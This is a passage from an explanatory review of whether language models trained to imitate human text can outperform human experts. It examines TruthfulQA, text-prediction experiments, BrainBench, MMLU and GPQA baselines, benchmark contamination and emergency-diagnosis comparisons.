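To test them, the researchers needed writers whose knowledge they controlled completely. They took a network of real facts and had another language model replace the people, places and things with fictional ones, so that the facts could not have been in any model's training data. They then simulated experts who each knew some of the facts and believed false versions of the rest. The experts wrote paragraphs of simple sentences, such as ones naming a person's employer, and the researchers trained a model on these paragraphs. Finally, they tested the model on completing every true fact.

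In the denoising experiment, every expert wrote about everything and made mistakes at random. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model got over 80% right when it chose the likeliest answer, because the experts made different mistakes. At temperature 1, it scored close to the experts' 20%.

Selection can work even at temperature 1, where a model samples answers in proportion to the text. A lawyer might be right about law 90% of the time and about medicine 50% of the time, while a doctor has the reverse figures. Over both subjects, each is right 70% of the time. If the lawyer writes nine tenths of the text about law and the doctor writes nine tenths of the text about medicine, the model is right $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 86\%$ of the time, which is better than either expert overall. This doesn't contradict the proof by Zhang and colleagues, because here the two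 experts aren't equally likely to answer a given question.

Abreu and colleagues derive a condition that two experts $a$ and $b$ must meet for this to work:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_x(f_a) - r_x(f_b))\,(g(a\mid x) - g(b\mid x))\big] > 0$$

The first bracket is how much better $a$ is than $b$ on question $x$, and the second is how much more likely $a$ is to be the one writing about it. On average, the person who knows more about a question has to write more about it. If the lawyer and the doctor wrote equally about both subjects, the model would score 70% at temperature 1 and beat neither of them.

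In the experiment, the researchers divided the facts into 5,000 areas and varied how strictly the experts kept to what they knew. With enough experts, the model came close to a perfect score even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts. It did better the more strictly they kept to their own areas. The researchers built that tendency into the training data, so the result doesn't show how often it holds on the internet.

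Generalisation was much harder. The researchers asked questions that required combining two facts, such as the birthplace of a company's founder, where one expert knew the founder and another knew the birthplace. To teach the model the format, they trained it on up to 80,000 two-step facts that a single expert knew. It then answered 34% of the questions that no single expert could answer. Simple shortcuts, such as guessing the most common answer of the right type, scored 20%. Rewording the single facts in different ways raised the model's score to 37%.

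Letting the model write out the intermediate step raised its accuracy to over 60%. It could already recall the individual facts almost perfectly, but couldn't reliably combine them without that step. Abreu and colleagues point out that writing it out turns a generalisation problem into a selection problem, since some expert knows each step.

A model could use these routes to answer questions that no living person can, although every fact it used would already be on record somewhere. That is enough to refute the claim that models can't outperform the best individual person. It doesn't answer Silver and Sutton's objection about new theorems and technologies, and Abreu and colleagues say their framework doesn't cover the discovery of new skills.

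### When many people share a mistake

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) designed the 817 questions in *TruthfulQA* so that a model could get them wrong by imitating people. Some people answer these questions wrongly because of a misconception, on subjects including health, law and superstition. One question was what happens if you smash a mirror. The smallest version of GPT-3 replied that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, and the largest replied that you will have seven years of bad luck.

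The human baseline of 94% came from one person, who answered 250 of the questions with internet access and a suggested limit of two minutes each. The best model result was 58%, from the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-3 did worse as it got bigger.

| Who answered | True | Informative | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 350 million parameters | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% |
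| GPT-3, 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion, truthful prompt | 58.1% | 63.3% | 21.4% |
| Human participant | 94% | – | 87% |

The first column makes the decline look worse than it was, because Lin and colleagues counted "No comment" and irrelevant remarks as true, and small models made many such remarks. The truthful prompt also helped mostly by making the model decline to answer. The last column is a better measure because it counts only answers that were both true and useful. Their share did not increase when GPT-3 grew from 1.3 billion to 175 billion parameters, and the larger model mostly gave false answers where the smaller one had given empty ones.

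The models always gave the most likely continuation. This made the chess models better than their sources, but here it made the models worse than theirs, as the example of the shared mistake predicts. Selection couldn't help either if people who believe a superstition write about it more than people who have checked whether it is true.

The misconceptions seemed to be the problem, rather than the questions being awkward just for GPT-3. The researchers had kept 437 of the questions because the largest version of GPT-3 tended to get them wrong, but another family of models, which they hadn't used for filtering, also got less truthful with size. When the researchers changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better, so the larger models were usually more capable of answering correctly.

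Lin and colleagues concluded that making models bigger was less promising than training them towards something other than imitation. The next models added various kinds of further training or better-filtered text, and they improved again with size, but slowly. A straight-line extrapolation in an appendix predicted that OpenAI's InstructGPT would score only 48% on the multiple-choice version at $10^{20}$ parameters, hundreds of millions of times the size of GPT-3. Progress was faster than that, as the researchers had expected.

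In January 2025, *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* reported that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to the human baseline on a new version of TruthfulQA with two options per question. Larger base models now seemed to do better than smaller ones, although it was uncertain whether this held when models wrote their own answers. Base models still scored well below post-trained models that did equally well on other tests.

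Those later scores call for some caution. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on the old multiple-choice version without seeing the questions, by exploiting patterns in the answers. The benchmark's creators responded with the two-option version. Nearly all the models they tested scored higher on it than on the old one, which suggests the models hadn't been relying on those patterns. The questions had also been public since 2021, so some models may have trained on them (contamination).

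The original result shows that imitating human text can make a model perform worse than a careful person, and that scale alone may not help for a while. The later results are evidence against this limit being permanent. When a model has learned both a superstition and the facts, its answer depends on which one the prompt appears to call for, and post-training seems to make it give the facts more often.

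### People against models at predicting text

Models and people can also compete at the task that models are trained on. In 2020 this was still an open question. In a discussion on LessWrong, *where is human level on text prediction gpts task*, Branwen assumed that human level was about half of GPT-3's loss of 1.73 and put the result into OpenAI's formula:

$$2.57\,(3640\,x)^{-0.048} = 0.86, \qquad x \approx 2.2\ \text{million}$$

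A model would need about 2.2 million times GPT-3's computation to predict text as well as people. The number is so large because loss falls slowly as computation grows. With an exponent of 0.048, halving the loss takes $2^{1/0.048}$, or nearly two million, times the computation. Branwen calculated that this might be possible by 2027 if the largest training runs kept growing as fast as they had been, which he thought a little unlikely. If only efficiency improved, a training run that size would cost about $1 billion in 2038.

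Another participant concluded that GPT-3 was probably already superhuman. Its loss of 1.73 nats per token is about 2.5 bits, or 0.62 bits per character at four characters per token. Estimates for people were higher, from about 0.65 to 1.10. This calculation couldn't settle the matter because the human estimates came from printed texts and GPT-3's loss came from web text. Branwen's assumption couldn't settle it either.

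The person who asked the question concluded that if GPT-3 had already passed people at predicting text, later, much larger models might still have huge blind spots.

A supposed measurement circulating at the time put perplexity at 12 for people and 20.5 for GPT-3. Shlegeris and colleagues traced the human figure to a study in which people rated how human various sentences sounded. The study's researchers had fitted a curve to the ratings of some weak models and extended it far beyond them to guess human perplexity. The two figures also came from different sets of text.

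The researchers' first experiment compared people with GPT-3 directly. People guessed 29% of tokens correctly, and GPT-3 guessed 56%. Participants saw the right answer after each guess, so they could learn as they went. The researchers excluded the 6.3% of tokens that people could not enter on the website. In an earlier study using a podcast transcript, the combined guesses of 50 people were right 28% of the time, and GPT-2 was right 36% of the time.

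Counting correct guesses leaves out how confident a predictor is. To estimate people's perplexity, the researchers would have needed each person's probability for all 50,000 or so tokens, which nobody could provide. They used the fact that a probability can be recovered from ratios. If $h(x \mid c)$ is the probability a person gives to token $x$ after the text $c$, then for the true token $y$

$$h(y \mid c) = \left(\sum_{x} \frac{h(x \mid c)}{h(y \mid c)}\right)^{-1}$$

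If there were only two alternatives to the true token and someone thought each was half as likely as it, the relative likelihoods would sum to $1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2$, so the true token would have a probability of $1/2$, or 50%.

Shlegeris and colleagues used a website to show people two possible next tokens, the true one and an alternative proposed by a small version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters, and asked how likely each was to be right. From 1,640 comparisons by 54 people, they estimated that people were worse than this small model at predicting the next token.

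This second result is less certain than the first because the method treats everyone as having the same probabilities and heavily penalizes overconfidence. Participants could choose only 11 probabilities, from 1% to 99%, and some found the scoring hard to understand. The researchers think that part of the deficit came from people being bad at stating probabilities rather than at predicting language. Nobody has trained at this task for years the way professionals train at Go. The researchers accept that some people might beat the smaller models with enough practice, but they doubt that even the best could beat much larger ones.

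Even so, Branwen's estimate was far too high. GPT-3 had already outperformed the people in the experiment, with no extra computation. People wrote more coherent text than GPT-2 but predicted text less well, which supports Yudkowsky's claim that prediction can be harder than writing. Prediction can be harder because it requires weighing all the plausible continuations instead of producing one good one.

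Much of the models' advantage may be memory. Oh and Linzen (2025) note in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* that an English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by age 12, while Meta's Llama 3 was trained on up to 15 trillion. Readers can predict the end of "Elvis Presley was born in the city of" only if they know he was born in Tupelo. Models can also retrieve the exact wording of a passage from thousands of words earlier, which people can't.

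Oh and Linzen's evidence comes from reading times, since people slow down at words they don't expect. Up to about 2022, models that predicted text better also matched these delays better. The relationship then reversed, because newer models assigned high probabilities to words that surprised human readers. The mismatch was especially large for proper names and grew with model size. This evidence is only correlational, but *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* raises the same possibility about the results of Shlegeris and colleagues, and adds that a model could outperform people at next-token prediction and still plan poorly.

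A model can beat people by remembering more names, but that is little evidence about whether it can reason better than an expert. Testing this requires predictions that are hard to look up, such as the results of new experiments. BrainBench tests predictions of this kind in neuroscience.

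## How do base models score on expert-level tests before any reinforcement learning?

### Predicting the results of experiments

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024, Nature Human Behaviour) introduced BrainBench, a test of predicting a study's results from the background and methods in its abstract.

The test has 200 pairs of abstracts. One abstract in each pair was published in the Journal of Neuroscience in 2023. The other is a neuroscientist's altered version, with the same background and methods but a different result. The neuroscientist might swap the roles of two brain regions or turn a decrease into an increase, then adjust the rest of the abstract to keep it coherent. The task is to pick the real abstract, and guessing gets half of them right on average.

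People read both versions and chose one. With the models, Luo and colleagues never asked for an answer. They calculated each model's perplexity on both versions and counted the less surprising one as its choice:

$$X_{\text{chosen}} = \begin{cases} X_{\text{orig}} & \text{if } e^{L(X_{\text{orig}})} < e^{L(X_{\text{alt}})} \\ X_{\text{alt}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $L$ is the log-perplexity of an abstract, so $e^{L}$ is its perplexity. The two versions start with the same words, and a model gives those words the same probabilities in both. The choice therefore depends on which version's results, and whatever follows them, fit better with the background and methods.

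The 15 models averaged 81.4% and the 171 neuroscientists averaged 63.4%. Every model beat the neuroscientists' average. The human score rose to 66.2% when the researchers counted only answers from the top fifth of neuroscientists by self-rated expertise on each question. Models with 7 billion parameters did about as well as larger ones.

Base models also beat the chat-tuned versions of the same models, by about 3 percentage points on average, so post-training can't be the source of the models' lead. Luo and colleagues suspect that training a model to hold conversations impairs its scientific inference.

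### Could the models have remembered the abstracts?

The training text might have included the abstracts or earlier drafts of them. Luo and colleagues looked for signs of this by comparing each model's perplexity on a passage with how much zlib, a file-compression program, could shrink it. If a passage is hard to compress but a model predicts it easily, the model has probably memorised it. They found this pattern for the Gettysburg Address but not for the BrainBench abstracts.

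That check can only catch text that a model has seen many times. For some models, the researchers knew which papers had been in the training data, and those papers scored much the same as papers that had not. They take this to mean that a model that sees a paper once absorbs it as part of a general pattern instead of storing its wording.

Two other checks are more convincing. The models did no better on abstracts from early 2023 than on those from late 2023, even though the earlier ones had more time to get into training data. The researchers also trained a small model from scratch on published neuroscience papers, leaving out preprints and everything in BrainBench, and it still beat the human experts.

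The models did much worse when Luo and colleagues gave them only the sentences that differed. If the models had been succeeding by detecting clumsy edits, they should have done nearly as well, so most of their advantage came from connecting the results with the background and methods.

The models don't seem to have been copying experts' judgement either, since the correlation between which questions models and people found difficult was only 0.15, compared with 0.75 between one model and another. A follow-up, *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024), found that models trained on text in reverse order also did very well on BrainBench, which makes the difference from human reading even clearer.

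Training on more text also helped, raising the score of one of the 7-billion-parameter models by 3% after a further 1.3 billion tokens from neuroscience journals. The model was still trained to predict what people had written, with no reward for correct answers.

BrainBench is therefore strong evidence that pretraining alone can make a model outperform specialists. It tests what a base model learns to do, doesn't require a clever prompt, and has answers that nobody could have written down before the experiments. Models could predict many of these results from existing human data that didn't contain them, which is relevant to Silver and Sutton's argument that such data can't contain new discoveries.

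The test is narrow, though. Choosing between two results that a neuroscientist has written out is much easier than thinking of the right one, or of the experiment. The test also doesn't compare the models with the best individual expert, because each neuroscientist judged only about six pairs, which is too few to tell an outstanding forecaster from a lucky one. Many of the neuroscientists were doctoral students. The pairs may also vary in quality, but *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* later used 100 pairs in which GPT-4 had written the false versions, and the models still clearly did better than the neuroscientists, though by a smaller margin.

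### MMLU and its expert

Researchers have mostly relied on MMLU for a longer record across many fields. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the test, which has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students collected the questions from free online sources, including practice material for the United States medical licensing examination. One question asks which damaged blood vessel explains a man's low blood calcium after surgeons remove his thyroid.

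A base model continues whatever text it is given, so the researchers wrote a prompt that looked like an answer sheet. It contained up to five solved questions on the same subject, then a new question, then "Answer:". Of the letters A, B, C and D, they took the one with the highest probability of being the next token as the model's answer. Putting solved examples in the prompt is called few-shot prompting, or 5-shot when there are five.

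GPT-3 scored 43.9% on the multiple-choice test MMLU, where guessing would get 25%. The three smaller versions did no better than guessing. GPT-3's scores ranged from 69% on US foreign policy to 26% on college chemistry, and nine of its ten worst subjects were science or math subjects that involve a lot of calculation. For example, it could state the rule for the order of operations but calculated $(1+1)\times 2$ as 3.

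People without special training recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk scored 34.5%, so GPT-3 was already ahead of ordinary people on this kind of question in 2020. This counts against Finnveden's suggestion that a model trained on human text would do little better than the average person.

Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert-level accuracy at 89.8%, a figure that later papers often quote as the human score. For exams with published results, they used the score of a candidate at the 95th percentile, which was about 87% for the medical licensing questions. For the rest, they made "an educated guess". They did not have a group of experts take the test.

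No single person could reach 89.8%, because the figure combines the score of a strong medical candidate with that of a strong law candidate, and so on through the subjects. But within each subject it represents someone who did very well in an exam, and the best doctors and lawyers may be much better than that. A model that scored 90% would know more across all the subjects than any one person, but it might not beat the best person in any of them.

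Base models approached this figure quickly. In December 2021, *Scaling Language Models*, from the AI company DeepMind, reported a score of 60% for the company's model Gopher, already above the 57.1% forecast for June 2022. In March 2023, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* reported 86.4% for the base version of GPT-4.

### GPT-4 before and after post-training

OpenAI also tested GPT-4 on exams written for people, and ran the multiple-choice sections on both the base model and the model after reinforcement learning from human feedback. The prompts contained solved questions with explanations. The model wrote its own explanation for each new question before choosing an answer, so it could do some reasoning.

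On multiple-choice exam questions, the GPT-4 base model averaged 73.7% and the post-trained model 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that the model's exam ability came mainly from pretraining and that RL had not significantly affected it. The best-known results, such as a score in the top tenth on a simulated bar exam, came from the post-trained model. But since the two versions' multiple-choice scores were nearly equal, post-training probably added little of the legal knowledge behind the bar exam score. Post-training mainly let users ask a question plainly and get an answer without first providing solved examples.

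The comparison uses an average, which can hide gains on some exams if scores fell on others, and it leaves out the essays. It also doesn't cover RL from verifiable rewards, which came into wide use later and produced DeepSeek's large gain on the AIME.

GPT-4's weak results suggest why that later training could help so much. The same post-trained model that did so well on the bar exam was in the bottom 5% on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, and between the 6th and 12th percentiles on the AMC 10, a school mathematics competition. It knew plenty about programming and mathematics but could not work reliably through many steps, which people seldom write down in full. After pretraining and RL from human feedback, the model was close to strong candidates in some subjects but still a poor competitor in others, so its abilities had not levelled off together at a single "human level".

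### Open base models up to 2026

Most later scores come from developers who release their base models for anyone to download. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (December 2024) compared DeepSeek's new base model with Llama 3.1 405B, the largest base model Meta had released. DeepSeek's model scored higher on most benchmarks, although it used only 37 billion parameters for each token, while Meta's used all 405 billion.

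By then MMLU was becoming too easy, and developers added harder tests. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions in 14 subjects, relies more on reasoning, and gives up to ten options per question. GPQA has graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, on which experts in the subject scored about 65%. The table shows base models' scores. Those for GPQA are on its main set of 448 questions.

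| Who or what | Score published | Prompt | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained people | 2020 | – | 34.5% | – | – | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| Expert level | 2020 (MMLU) | – | 89.8% (estimate) | – | about 65% | Hendrycks and colleagues (MMLU) |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 5-shot | 43.9% | – | – | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| Gopher | 2021 | 5-shot | 60.0% | – | – | DeepMind |
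| GPT-4 base | March 2023 | 5-shot | 86.4% | – | – | OpenAI |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Base | 2026 | 5-shot | 87.8% | 65.5% | – | DeepSeek |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 2026 | 5-shot | 88.7% | 68.3% | – | DeepSeek |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base | 2026 | 5-shot | 90.1% | 73.5% | – | DeepSeek |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-Base | September 2026 | 5-shot | – | 74.1% | – | DeepSeek |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | November 2026 | Few-shot | 81.1% | 59.9% | 50.9% | Qin and colleagues |
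| Hy3-preview-Base (Tencent) | November 2026 | Few-shot | 84.2% | 72.4% | 47.5% | Qin and colleagues |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base (Xiaomi) | November 2026 | Few-shot | 84.7% | 78.3% | 50.9% | Qin and colleagues |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base (Baidu) | November 2026 | Few-shot | 86.9% | 75.4% | 59.2% | Qin and colleagues |

DeepSeek's scores come from *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). The last four rows come from *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), for which Qin, Xie and colleagues tested four Chinese base models themselves.

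DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base scores 0.3 points above the expert estimate on MMLU. That estimate is partly guesswork, and DeepSeek treats gaps of 0.3 points or less as ties when it compares its own models, so the model has matched the estimate but not clearly passed it. On GPQA, all four models that Qin and colleagues tested scored below the experts.

MMLU scores rose by more than 40 points between GPT-3 and GPT-4, but by fewer than 4 between GPT-4 and DeepSeek's best base model three years later. Scores have to plateau as they approach the maximum of 100%, so the share of remaining errors that a model eliminates is a fairer measure of progress. Between DeepSeek-V3.2-Base and DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, error rates fell by similar proportions on MMLU (19%, from 12.2% to 9.9%) and MMLU-Pro (23%, from 34.5% to 26.5%).

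Knowledge of obscure facts improved even more between the same two models, from 28.3% to 55.2% on a version of SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Scores on competition-style mathematics rose less, from 60.5% to 64.5%. Base models in 2026 are still better at recalling facts than at working out answers, as GPT-3 was.

Small base models have also improved a lot. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) lists a score of 74.2% on MMLU for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B-Base, which has about 4 billion parameters. That is 30 points higher than GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The Alibaba model also scored 40.2% on GPQA's main set. In *No Second Run* (2026), three base models with roughly 30 billion parameters each scored between 67% and 69% on MMLU-Pro, about the same as DeepSeek reports for its much larger V4-Flash-Base. This progress is evidence of better training methods and data more than evidence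 about whether imitation has a fixed ceiling, since smaller models would be expected to catch up like this even if there were a ceiling and GPT-4 had been close to it.

### The same model with different scores

The table lists DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base twice, once with DeepSeek's scores and once with those from Qin and colleagues. DeepSeek reports higher scores on MMLU (88.7% against 81.1%) and MMLU-Pro (68.3% against 59.9%). But it reports a lower score on SuperGPQA, a larger collection of graduate-level questions (46.5% against 51.7%), which makes it less likely that DeepSeek was inflating its own model's results.

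The test set-up can move a base model's score by 5 to 8 points in either direction. That is more than the gap between GPT-4 and DeepSeek's best base model on MMLU, so scores from different laboratories shouldn't be used to rank base models with similar scores.

A base model's score depends on how the test is run. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU with solved examples in the prompt but about 37.7% without them. Testers can also take the answer from the probabilities the model assigns to the answer letters, which gives it no chance to reason in writing, or let it write out its reasoning first. *MobileMoE* (2026) compares three ways of running MMLU-Pro that differ on points like these, though for models that have already had some post-training. Base models are more sensitive to such choices than chat-tuned models because they only continue the prompt.

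These problems mostly make base models look worse than they are. A poor prompt can hide knowledge a model has, but no prompt can supply the answer to a question about thyroid surgery unless it contains that answer. A single attempt can also understate what a model knows, because a base model that gets a problem wrong once will often get it right on another try. The highest score from a properly run test is therefore the best estimate of what a base model knows, and even that may be too low.

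### When the questions are in the training data

Contamination has the opposite effect. Qin and colleagues looked for it by giving each base model a few solved questions and one new question, then letting it keep writing after it answered. A base model continues with more questions in the same style. If it writes out other questions from the same test, word for word and with the right answers, it must have seen them before.

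ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, from memory. After solving one problem, it wrote out the next four in order, including the original typo "examble". It also reproduced 34.6% of GPQA's main set and 6.9% of MMLU. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced none of GPQA and almost none of MMLU. Its training data may still have included test questions, because a model can benefit from a question it can't recite.

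Qin and colleagues then recalculated the scores with every leaked question marked wrong. ERNIE's GPQA score fell from 59.2% to 32.8%, and its average across 20 tests went from the highest of the four models to the lowest. DeepSeek's GPQA score didn't change.

Marking leaked questions wrong is deliberately harsh, because the model would have answered some of them correctly anyway. The published figures allow a gentler correction, which is to leave those questions out. Without the leaked 34.6%, ERNIE answered

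$$\frac{32.8}{100 - 34.6} \approx 50\%$$

of the remaining GPQA questions correctly, almost exactly what DeepSeek's and Xiaomi's models scored on the whole set. On the leaked questions it got about 76%. Contamination therefore added roughly 9 points to its GPQA score, which was all of its lead over those models. The same calculation for MMLU gives about 86.5% on the questions that didn't leak, compared with 86.9% overall. (Both estimates assume that the leaked questions were about as hard as the others.)

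Detectable contamination is thus serious for some models and some tests, but it doesn't explain why base models in general do well on MMLU. In 2023, OpenAI also found that a minority of the exam questions it used to test GPT-4 were in the model's training data, so it reran each exam without them and reported the lower score. Parts of another benchmark, BIG-bench, had accidentally got into the training data too, and OpenAI left it out of the results.

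Developers sometimes add test-like material to pretraining data on purpose. OpenAI included part of the training set of GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, in GPT-4's pretraining data. This wasn't cheating, because the model wasn't trained on the test questions, but it shows that even then a base model's training data was not just text collected from the web.

### Text written by other models

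Text from other language models is harder to correct for than contamination. As more of it gets into pretraining data, a base model's high score becomes weaker evidence against the imitation ceiling, because the model may be imitating solutions written by models that have been through RL.

Developers remove some of this material. For its V4 models, DeepSeek filtered out mass-produced and templated web pages to reduce the risk of model collapse, in which models get worse by training on the output of earlier models. For V4.1-Flash, it also removed poor machine translations and text from "less capable models", reasoning that they mostly reword text already in the data.

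But these filters are for quality, and DeepSeek wasn't trying to keep its data purely human. Good text from a capable model could pass both. Late in V4's training, before post-training, DeepSeek also added agentic data (records of programs using tools to carry out tasks), which usually comes from language models. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes experiments in which models help produce training data, in preparation for using synthetic text on a large scale. Developers have also changed how they test base models. *K2-V2* (2025) reports testing its base model on problems from the 2025 AIME with a prompt designed to bring out reasoning, a test that people once kept for models after post-training.

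DeepSeek does not report how much machine-written text remains in its data, so that text's effect on the MMLU score of 90.1% cannot be determined. Measuring the effect would require training two base models with the same amount of computation, one on a mixture like DeepSeek's and one on text written only by people.

Older evidence is much less affected by this problem. OpenAI had a working version of GPT-4 in December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT's release, so its pretraining text dates from before chatbot writing became common online. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how it built the dataset and may have added synthetic text. Even so, GPT-4's score of 86.4% is the best evidence that imitating people was enough to bring a model close to strong exam candidates across dozens of subjects. The cleanest case of surpassing specialists is a much smaller model that Luo and colleagues trained from scratch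 and tested on BrainBench. It had learned only from published neuroscience papers, without seeing the test answers or being rewarded for correct ones.

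## On which question sets have models outscored domain experts, and are the comparisons fair?

The expert score on MMLU was partly a guess. Experts did answer the questions on several later tests, and models have since outscored them on most of those tests. The significance of these results depends on who the experts were, what tools and time they had, and how researchers combined their answers into one score.

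### How GPQA got its expert score

David Rein and colleagues released GPQA, short for Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A, in 2023. Each question has four answer choices. "Google-proof" means that a clever person from another field should usually get the questions wrong, even with a search engine.

One of the test's creators explains in a post on an NYU site how they made it. An expert wrote each question and could revise it after a second expert in the same field tried to answer it. A third expert then tried it. Three skilled people from other fields also attempted each question with web access, spending more than 35 minutes on it on average, partly because right answers earned large bonuses. Pay averaged almost $100 an hour, and the dataset cost about $120,000.

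The experts chose the writer's answer 65% of the time. The outsiders chose it 34% of the time, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Rein and colleagues reported that GPT-4 scored 39%. The model had come close to strong exam candidates on MMLU, but here it did only slightly better than outsiders with a search engine and far worse than the experts.

Some of the experts' errors were really the question writers' errors. The creators read what the experts wrote whenever they disagreed with the writer, and in a quarter of these cases the expert had described making a mistake. Counting those cases as agreement gives

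$$65\% + 0.25 \times 35\% \approx 74\%$$

The 74% figure is an estimate of how many of the questions have a single defensible answer, so up to 26% may be ambiguous or wrong. Lists of human baselines sometimes include this figure, but no expert scored 74%.

### Four baselines for the same model

Developers usually report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. It includes only questions that both experts answered correctly, or that one answered correctly and the other got wrong through a clear mistake.

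OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (September 2024) introduced o1, a model trained with large-scale RL to reason at length before answering. It scored 77.3% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 50.6% for GPT-4o, which had no such training. OpenAI also recruited experts with PhDs to answer the questions, and they scored just under 70%, according to a news story quoted in Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*. OpenAI called o1 the first model to beat experts on this test, but the result depends on which experts are chosen.

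| Expert figure | What it measures | o1's 77.3% compared with it |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | Experts on every question collected, before any filtering | 12 points above |
| Just under 70% | OpenAI's own recruits on Diamond | More than 7 points above |
| 74% | Estimated share of collected questions that are sound | 3 points above, but this is not an expert score |
| 81.3% | The original experts on Diamond | 4 points below |

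The company Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page sets the 65% beside Diamond scores, although that figure comes from the full collection. The 81.3%, which the online catalogue LabIndex lists, does come from Diamond, but the selection rule inflates it. Since at least one of the two experts had to be right about every question, their average could not have fallen below 50% however hard the questions were. If both were right on a share $p$ of the questions and only one was right on the rest, then

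$$p + \frac{1-p}{2} = 0.813, \qquad p \approx 0.63$$

On more than a third of the questions in Diamond, only one of the two experts was right. New experts would probably have scored lower than these two, because the questions were selected using the pair's answers.

The experts OpenAI recruited are the best baseline of the four because they answered the same questions as o1 and had no part in choosing them. The model outscored them, but much of its score came from physics, where it got 92.8%, compared with 69.2% in biology and 64.7% in chemistry. The single expert average across all three subjects doesn't show whether o1 beat the chemists. OpenAI cautioned that the result did not make o1 more capable than a PhD "in all respects".

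Later scores make the choice of baseline less important. The directory There's An AI For That lists a developer-reported score of 93.2% for GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 on its *GPQA Diamond* page. Epoch AI, a research group, found that most developer-reported GPQA scores matched those from independent runs. GPT-6 Astra has the top score on Artificial Analysis's ranking, at 96.3%. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped the test from its main index in September 2026 because models had saturated it, and Vals AI has stopped adding new models to its *GPQA Diamond* ranking, which had a top score of 95.45%.

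At this level, the flawed questions start to matter. LabIndex cites an estimate by Epoch AI that about 8% of Diamond may be invalid. A model that knew all the science, and guessed on the invalid questions, would score about 94%:

$$92\% + 0.25 \times 8\% = 94\%$$

GPT-6 Astra is about 2 points higher, a difference of four or five questions. It may have inferred the intended answers to flawed questions. The creator's post describes a quantum computing question whose official answer contained a mathematical error, though a physicist could still tell which option was intended. Contamination could have the same effect, since one base model that Qin and colleagues tested could recite a third of GPQA's main set. Either way, the last few points are not evidence of scientific ability. The lead over OpenAI's experts is more than 26 points, which is far too large for a handful of bad questions to explain.

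### Doctors and emergency patients

Diagnosis gives a more realistic comparison because the doctor or model has to write an answer instead of choosing one. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) compared o1 with two attending physicians (fully qualified senior doctors) on 79 emergency department cases from a Boston hospital.

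o1 and the two physicians listed possible diagnoses at three points in each case: when the patient arrived and a nurse assessed the urgency (triage), when an emergency doctor first saw the patient, and when the hospital admitted the patient to a ward or intensive care. Two other attending physicians then graded the lists without knowing who had written them. In more than 80% of cases, the graders said they couldn't tell whether the model or a physician had written the list, so the style of the answers probably didn't reveal which were o1's.

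| Exact or very close diagnosis | Triage | Emergency doctor | Admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 65.8% | 69.6% | 79.7% |
| Physician 1 | 54.4% | 60.8% | 75.9% |
| Physician 2 | 48.1% | 50.6% | 68.4% |

Converted back into cases, o1's lead over the better physician was nine at triage, seven at the second point and three at admission. A lead of three cases in 79 could easily be luck. The larger lead at triage is more convincing, and the version published in *Science* in April 2026, whose title no longer contains the word "superhuman", had a similar result. According to the medical reference service epocrates, that version used 76 cases, and at triage o1 got 67.1% against 50.0% and 55.3% for the physicians.

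Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) reports that the model worked only from the electronic records available at the time. The two physicians also gave their opinions from records, so the comparison is even, but it leaves out what a doctor learns by examining a patient. Brodeur and colleagues add that emergency doctors mostly decide where a patient should go and what to do immediately, and an exact diagnosis is often less urgent. Two physicians are far too few to represent the profession, and they were not chosen as its best diagnosticians.

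The study's other experiments included many more doctors but often very few cases. One used results from an earlier study in which 50 general physicians worked through six diagnostic cases. Their median score was 74% with ordinary resources and 76% with GPT-4's help. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, and o1-preview, an early version of o1, scored 97%. The 20-point difference between o1-preview and the doctors with ordinary resources was not statistically significant, because six cases are too few to rule out chance. The preprint describes the model as superhuman in every experiment, which goes beyond this evidence.

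The results also depended on what was graded. In another experiment, graders scored written assessments on how well they set out their reasoning. Out of 80 assessments, o1-preview got full marks on 78, GPT-4 on 47, attending physicians on 28 and doctors in training on 16. But on the same patients, o1-preview was not significantly better at listing the dangerous diagnoses that a doctor must not miss. A busy doctor has little reason to write down every step, so the reasoning scores probably exaggerate the difference in clinical skill.

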